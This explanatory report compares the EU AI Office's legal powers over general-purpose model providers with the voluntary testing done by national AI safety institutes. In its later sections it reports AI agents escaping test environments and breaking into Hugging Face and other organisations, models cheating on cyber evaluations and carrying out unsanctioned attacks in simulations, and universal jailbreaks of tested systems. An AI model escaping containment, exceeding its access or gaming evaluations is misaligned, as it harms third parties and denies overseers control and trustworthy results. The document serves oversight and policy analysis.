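# How the EU AI Office and national AI safety institutes overlap in overseeing general-purpose AI

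## The AI Office, the safety institutes and how their mandates came to overlap

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI models, the large models that run products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. It does this under the AI Act, a regulation the EU adopted in 2024. AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced models. The UK and the US announced the first ones in 2023, and other countries followed. The AI Office and the institutes look at many of the same models, but the Office has legal powers over companies, while the institutes mostly depend on companies' consent.

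In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that scientists at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) were evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with their developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. If Google places Argon on the EU market, the model also comes under the AI Act. The Commission can then demand information about it, request access to run its own evaluation and fine Google, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Act applies even though Google is American, because Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they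 are based. The UK AISI and the Commission may therefore both measure the same model's ability to, say, break into computer networks, although only the Commission has a legal right to do so.

### Which models the law singles out

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many downstream systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The provider is the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

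The Act places heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models that it treats as a source of systemic risk. These providers must evaluate their models, then assess and reduce the risks. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

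Capability is hard to establish from the outside, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and hence systemic risk, when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations, such as one multiplication). A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training data. By that rule a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the line after roughly 17 trillion tokens:

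6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25

This is only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document of July 2025, makes the broad legal definition more concrete. Providers can use it to show that they meet their duties, and most providers of the most advanced models have signed it. It lists four harms: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relays reporting by Politico, describes much the same four as the serious threats that the Commission had singled out. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the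 Commission also mentioned threats to fundamental rights when enforcement began in August 2026.

The Act instead classifies AI systems, meaning finished tools, by what people use them for. A program that screens job applicants, for example, is "high-risk" because of that use. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that can go into many machines, civilian or military. Such an engine may be dangerous before anyone knows which machine it will go into. The comparison helps explain why the Act gives models and systems different supervisors.

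### The AI Office and the national authorities

The AI Office is part of the European Commission rather than a separate agency. The Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), and the Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission. The Commission holds the powers over model providers, and the AI Office exercises them on its behalf. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has its own legal personality and does not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that ENISA was the EU body that got access in September 2026 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities.

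The European Commission's page *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff, in six units with two advisers. Much of the Office has little to do with supervising dangerous models, as it includes units for robotics, health and innovation policy. Unit A3, which is in charge of the most advanced models, had 37 officials in the summer of 2026, according to tportal, and had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025.

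The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for these models. The official reason, given in Recital 162, is to make the best use of expertise at EU level. Another argument is that a provider usually offers the same model across the EU. If 27 authorities examined it separately, each would need engineers who are hard to hire, and they could still reach different verdicts. By contrast, national authorities enforce EU data protection law and handle cross-border cases through a cooperation procedure.

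For most AI systems, however, the AI Act also relies on national authorities. Each member state must name at least one notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. The notifying authority designates the bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale. The market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market, and it can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Member states had to set this up by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin notes that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27.

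The line between a model and a system was never clear, because companies like OpenAI sell both. The 2024 text already made some allowance for this. Under Recital 161, the AI Office supervises a system when the same provider supplies the underlying model, and national authorities supervise all other systems. A national authority can also ask the AI Office for help when it cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model.

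In July 2026 the EU moved the line further towards Brussels. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) sets out. It made the AI Office's competence over such combined systems exclusive, and extended it in two directions:

- to systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the model;
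- to AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, as designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

The exceptions are wide. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists AI in products already covered by EU product legislation, certain high-risk systems, and AI for law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and the courts. The new competence applied from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began the same day.

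If a recruitment firm builds a screening tool on an OpenAI model, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. For OpenAI's own chat assistant, the AI Office supervises both the assistant and the model.

Under Recital 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission and the member states' authorities should make sure that their supervision does not create overlaps or divergent enforcement. But this concerns overlap between regulators, and safety institutes are not regulators. A national authority under the Act applies legal rules to products and can punish a company that breaks them, while a safety institute runs tests and does research but has no power to punish. A member state may have both, though the Act requires only the authorities.

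### Where the safety institutes came from

The institutes grew out of British policy. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when the UK also hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The US announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as a distinct type: technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their work centres on testing models, alongside research, standards and cooperation between governments and industry.

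The safety institutes differed considerably in funding and staff from the start. Araujo and colleagues put British funding at around £100 million, with dozens of researchers, and American funding at $10 million, with about a dozen staff. The institutes' names, which may include "safety", "security" or "standards", are also a poor guide to what they do.

| Country | Institute |
|---|---|
| **Outside the EU** | |
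| UK | AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025; a directorate of the science and technology department |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute; part of the Commerce Department's standards agency |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute; works on evaluations and on developing standards |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute; began with C$50 million |
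| South Korea | AI Safety Institute; opened in November 2024 at a state-funded research institute |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre; an existing body that the government designated as its safety institute in 2024 |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute; announced by the government in November 2025 |
| **Inside the EU** | |
| France | INESIA; dates from 2025 and links existing state bodies that work on AI evaluation and security |
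| Germany | A later arrival, and a test case for the idea that member states should examine models themselves |

NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes UK AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. However, it cannot compel a company to hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It has nonetheless had early access to models. In May 2026, the Commission was still in talks with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, which UK AISI had already tested directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

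The French and German institutes are in a more awkward position than the British one because their countries have agreed, through the AI Act, to leave the supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission. Either institute may test a model if the provider cooperates. But if the results look bad, neither the institute nor its country's market surveillance authority can use the Act to order the provider to do anything.

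### How the two mandates met

The AI Act began as a product law, which the Commission proposed in 2021, while the institutes began with a summit on extreme risks, but they arrived at nearly the same list of dangers. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments expressed particular concern about highly capable general-purpose models in cybersecurity and biotechnology, problems of control, and disinformation. These concerns closely match the four harms in the Code of Practice, though the Code's wording is broader on weapons and manipulation.

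Testing is a deliberate part of the AI Office's work. The Commission counts tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models among the Office's tasks, and one of its six units is called "AI Safety". In 2024, Araujo and colleagues noted the Office's double role as a regulator and something like a safety institute. They listed it among seven institute-like bodies worldwide, but observed that its mandate was much broader and stronger than those of the British, American and Japanese institutes.

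The mandates overlap only partly. The institutes often test models before release, but the EU has no pre-release check, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. The Commission still learns of some models early, because providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. In its first formal requests for information, in late August 2026, the Commission also asked providers about independent external evaluations of their models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

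The AI Office and the institutes also meet in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the announcement from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. The new name also suits the membership better, since the American institute had already dropped "safety" from its title and the EU's representative, the AI Office, is not an institute.

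France and the EU each have a seat in the Network, while Germany was not among its ten members in December 2025. The French institute and the AI Office can therefore compare methods there, although under the AI Act only the Commission can act against a provider. The Network's stated purpose is to exchange knowledge and align evaluation practices, so governments and companies still decide who tests a particular model.

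## How the AI Office can examine a model

Under the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk has to test the model itself, and the AI Office checks the work. The Office can ask for documents and other information, demand access to the model and order the provider to withdraw it from the EU market. By early December 2026, four months after these powers began, the Office had publicly used only its power to ask for information.

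### The provider's duties

Article 52 requires a provider to tell the Commission when a model meets the condition for systemic risk, normally the threshold of 10^25 operations. The provider has two weeks, counted from the moment it knows that the model will cross the line, which may be before training has finished. Article 55 adds four duties, which Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises. The provider must:

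- evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately look for weaknesses and ways to misuse it;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

A provider that publishes its model under an open licence has the same duties, though it can be exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules if the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

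The Act leaves these duties broad and does not specify, for example, how many tests are enough. The Code of Practice provides much of the detail. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, while the transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Commission accepts the Code as evidence of compliance and has promised signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed.

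The Commission can find that a provider has broken the Act even if it has signed the Code, and a provider that has not signed can prove compliance by other means. Under Article 55, only a European harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request, would create a legal presumption of compliance.

### From a request to a fine

Suppose a provider reports that its new model cannot help an amateur break into a company's network, and the AI Office doubts it. The Office would normally begin with a request for information under Article 91. It can ask for documents the provider must already keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. Here the Office might ask for the full test results and the exact version of the model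 that the provider tested.

The Office may also invite the provider to a "structured dialogue" about its internal tests and safeguards. If the provider can explain its results, this could make a formal evaluation unnecessary.

If doubts remain, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It must first consult the AI Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows an evaluation on either of two grounds:

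- to check whether the provider meets its duties, if the information from the Article 91 request is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Office's scientific panel.

The Office therefore has to ask for information before it tests a model for compliance. The text sets no such condition for investigating a systemic risk, so the Office could respond to a sudden danger by evaluating the model immediately. In the hacking example, the Office could use the compliance ground if the provider's test records were insufficient. If the records were complete but outside researchers had since used the model to break into a network, it could use the systemic-risk ground.

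#### What access means

To carry out the evaluation, the Commission can adopt a decision that requires the provider to give access. Article 92 mentions source code and APIs, the interfaces through which other software sends requests to a model. An API alone might show evaluators little more than a paying customer sees. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, makes clear that the Commission can ask for much more. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Besides APIs and source code, access may cover:

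- the model's weights, the numerical values that result from training;
- internal access at the provider;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and change the state of the system while evaluators interact with it.

The Commission can request any level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the Regulation does not limit it to that. Access to the weights is especially useful because evaluators can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then measure what it could do for someone who had stolen it. Evaluators using an ordinary interface might learn only that the model declines to help.

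The access must be appropriate to the aim of the evaluation. The Commission would struggle to justify a demand for weights if a test worked equally well through an API. The provider may not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the evaluation. The decision sets a deadline and can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which matter when a test consists of thousands of long runs.

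The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider with full logs could read the test questions and prepare its next model for them. The Commission can have independent experts evaluate the model on its behalf, under the same access rules.

#### Orders, fines and urgent cases

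Article 93 lists what the Commission can then demand. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the provider may have to fulfil neglected duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Another structured dialogue usually takes place before an order, and the provider can use it to offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

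Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned recalls on 11 September 2026, when a journalist asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents. A provider can fairly easily withdraw a model that runs on its own servers by blocking access from the EU, but nobody can take back open weights that people have already downloaded.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million, and at a turnover of €20 billion the ceiling would be €600 million. The Commission can impose fines for breaching the provider's main duties, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to the model. The ceiling is the same in each case, so a provider cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing access, although doing so might prevent evaluators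 from finding a more serious breach.

The Commission must open formal proceedings to impose a fine. It must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct in question to impose the fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. These rules apply only to fines, so the Commission can request information, evaluate a model and demand corrective measures without opening proceedings.

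Because this process could take many months, the European Commission's procedural regulation also provides for interim measures. Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can issue an urgent order against a provider, including an order to keep a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and if it finds on a first examination that the provider has infringed the Act. The measure would therefore be hard to use against a dangerous model whose provider had complied with the Act.

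### Models that are not yet on the market

The AI Office can use these powers only on models that the Act covers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, quoted in the annotated text of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read alone, this definition puts a model still in testing outside the Act, however capable it is.

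Other rules also apply during development. The duty to notify can arise during training. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's life cycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the first and usually longest phase of training. The Code calls for signatories to run lighter evaluations during development and to report on the model's risks before release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has also said that the rules cover the life cycle of models, according to Arab48.

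One way to reconcile the texts is to say that a company that plans to sell a model must start its risk work early, and that once the model is on the market, the Commission can examine how the company handled development. This reading works less well for a model that does harm before release or is never released.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. These cases raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue the research exemption puts testing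 out of the Commission's reach.

In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official instead said that the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The people who spoke to Bloomberg argued in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

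The official's argument is hard to reconcile with the definition, which depends on whether a company has placed the model on the market. An escape may affect the market, but the company has not offered the model to anyone. The argument about risk assessment fits Article 55 better, because that Article mentions development, but the Article still applies only to models that meet the definition. Whether the rules apply may therefore depend largely on which models were involved. If some of the agents ran on a model that was already on sale in the EU, the exclusion would not cover that model. The Commission wants to know whether any did, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

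*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces such difficulties to the design of the Act, which it argues tacitly assumes that a model or system has clear boundaries at deployment and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. An agent that attacks another company's servers during a test causes harm before deployment. The Commission's reading would close that gap, but a provider could challenge it in court as soon as the Commission based a binding decision on it.

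Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while newer ones had to comply from the start. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so it doesn't qualify for the transition period. The Commission may therefore have to treat GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model differently.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but at least some must have been sent earlier, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. A Commission spokesman told her that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received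 one.

The Office wrote to two groups:

| Recipients | What the Office asked about |
|---|---|
| Developers of some of the most advanced models | Security, external evaluations, monitoring after release |
| Companies that had not published a summary of their training content or joined informal talks with the Office | Compliance with EU copyright rules, and the missing summaries |

The size of each group is unclear. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, while the spokesman's figure seems to cover both groups.

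The Office's safety questions included how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The Office also asked what access companies give external evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations. Constantin, citing a speech by Virkkunen, reports that it also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

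Virkkunen described testing of very capable models by outside experts as an obligation under the Act. However, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model but does not specify who must do it. The more detailed expectations about outside evaluators are in the voluntary Code. The answers to these questions could still help the Office by showing how much independent testing takes place and how far companies act on it.

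OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, and both were already in talks with the Commission when its powers began. In September, the Commission would not say whether it had sent either company a formal request. Both later handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report that Constantin relays.

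The Commission asked further questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

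KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

There is no public sign that the AI Office has opened an evaluation under Article 92. It would have to consult the AI Board first. The Commission's summary of the Board's 18 November meeting, as relayed by Uuk, mentions no such consultation, although a public summary might leave out a confidential case. The cybersecurity agency ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. But nothing indicates that the Commission had appointed ENISA to evaluate them under Article 92.

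In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) called on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, market removal and fines. They argue that the most demanding duties now depend on what providers declare about themselves. If the Commission finds the November replies insufficient, it can evaluate the models for compliance, provided that the Act covers them. It could also start proceedings over a fine without testing the models first.

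## How safety institutes test models, and which tasks they share with the AI Office

UK AISI tests models that their developers agree to share, often before release. It gives its findings to the developer and publishes some of them. The American institute, CAISI, works in much the same way. Neither can demand access to a model, delay its release or make a company fix a problem.

### How UK AISI gets a model

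Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised UK AISI early access to their latest models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. The promise was voluntary, as are UK AISI's later agreements with individual companies. UK AISI's list of its work includes a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and one with Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft agreement covers tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards.

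UK AISI can't test every model. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, said it chose models by the estimated risk that they had harmful capabilities. It considered how much compute the developer had used for training and how accessible the model would be. The AI Act also relies on training compute, but its threshold creates legal duties for the provider, while UK AISI uses compute only to help decide which models to test.

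Testers usually use an API to reach a checkpoint, a saved version of the model that may have different safeguards from the version customers get. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given testers non-public tools and details of how the companies' safeguards work, according to *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). However, AISI often cannot train a model further to bring out its abilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a December 2025 summary of two years of tests, lists this among the reasons its results may understate what models can do. The Commission can demand deeper access, including to the weights.

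The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attributes developers' continued cooperation to the rigour of its evaluations. Companies also benefit from having skilled people look for weaknesses before criminals find them. But cooperation can stop for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to hold new models back, and AISI regained access only after 17 days.

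### What the tests cover

UK AISI's simplest capability tests are sets of questions and short tasks that software can mark. In longer tasks, a model might have to write a plan for a laboratory experiment, and testers score the plan for feasibility. In agent tasks, the model works towards a goal on its own in a simulated environment with tools.

Other studies measure how much a model helps people. In one, the AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with access to advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the models clearly helped, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

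Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to make a model break its developer's rules. The testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests. By December 2025, UK AISI had found one for every system it had tested. It also records how much work each attack took, because a pass-or-fail result would not distinguish between these systems. In two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on models released six months apart, experts broke the first model's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known technique, but needed more than seven hours and a new technique for the second. Safeguards in other areas were often weaker.

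UK AISI also tests whether models do harmful things that nobody asked for. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach victims through software or services they rely on.

In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached its answer before they trust a score. During another routine cyber evaluation, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. UK AISI published a report on the incident, which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and later changed the security of its test environment. The AI Office would face the same risk if it ran similar tests.

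### What happens to the findings

UK AISI gives its findings to the developer, which can use them to fix the model or its safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the institute also shares findings with its counterparts abroad and with national security partners.

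Under its 2024 policy, the AI Safety Institute withholds commercially sensitive and national security information from the public. It also keeps details of its methods confidential because people who knew them could manipulate the results. The policy describes the institute as a "secondary check" that does not declare models safe and is not responsible for companies' decisions to release them.

If UK AISI finds a serious weakness a week before a model's launch and the developer considers the risk acceptable, the testers can explain their evidence to the company and warn ministers, but they cannot postpone the launch or require a fix. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public testers and the company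 assess a model differently.

A House of Commons select committee wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit deployment. UK AISI would supply technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator would be Britain's counterpart to the AI Office, and its power to stop a launch would go beyond the EU's usual checks.

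The government had earlier promised to give the institute a basis in law, but it aimed to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, as the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* notes. The prime minister has asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

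### CAISI's agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its predecessor announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, which CAISI later renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

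The agreements cover research and testing before and after release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that refusals do not hide the model's abilities.

CAISI has closer formal links to national security work than readers might expect of a standards agency. Its agreements with developers allow tests in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. Any product improvements that developers make as a result are voluntary.

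President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept this approach. It directed agencies to create a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order ruled out mandatory licensing or approval, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

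A bill introduced in Congress in November would go much further. It would require developers to let the National Security Agency review their most powerful models before release, normally for 30 days, and generally to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment.

CAISI had become harder to follow by then. The Associated Press reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). The government had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's.

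### One test in detail: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, UK AISI tested how well Claude Mythos Preview could attack computer networks. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April, and UK AISI later described the work as pre-deployment testing.

The testers began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But each challenge tests particular skills in isolation, while a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across several machines.

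UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack and let it process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt.

Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Since three attempts reached all 32 steps, the average for the other seven must have been about 18:

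(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) / 7 ≈ 18

In its failed attempts, Mythos Preview got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did on average. Its advantage came largely from the three attempts it completed.

In May, UK AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). It also solved a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That network includes industrial equipment, and the April version had got stuck in the network's ordinary IT systems. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but solving the second network was a clear advance. Anthropic made that advance without launching a new model, so a test before release may soon be out of date.

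#### What the result means for real networks

UK AISI concluded from a simulation that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. The simulation did not test how the model would get that access. It also left out security staff who could respond and the defensive software that many companies use. The model could set off alerts without penalty, whereas in a real company an early alert might end the attack. The result therefore doesn't show whether Mythos Preview could take over a well-defended network.

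In other respects, the test may have understated the model's abilities. Its performance was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected better results with a higher limit. An attacker with enough money could pay for more and longer attempts.

Some sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. UK AISI's results support the claim that the models have similar skills, since GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because real defences, safeguards on the public model or a lack of interested attackers could each explain it even if the model had the skills that the test measured.

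UK AISI used its April results to urge organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep thorough logs. Its partner, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published advice on using AI models to find vulnerabilities. UK AISI could not impose any legal consequences on Anthropic based on the results.

If the AI Office had obtained the same score in an evaluation under Article 92, it would instead have had to decide whether Anthropic had assessed the risk properly and done enough to reduce it. The score alone would not prove a breach, because the AI Act does not forbid models from being good at hacking. The Office would also need Anthropic's risk assessment and evidence about the safeguards on the version available in the EU.

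### Following risks across many models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares results from many models to track how quickly dangers are growing, which a single evaluation cannot show. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 systems since November 2023, across cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards and effects on society.

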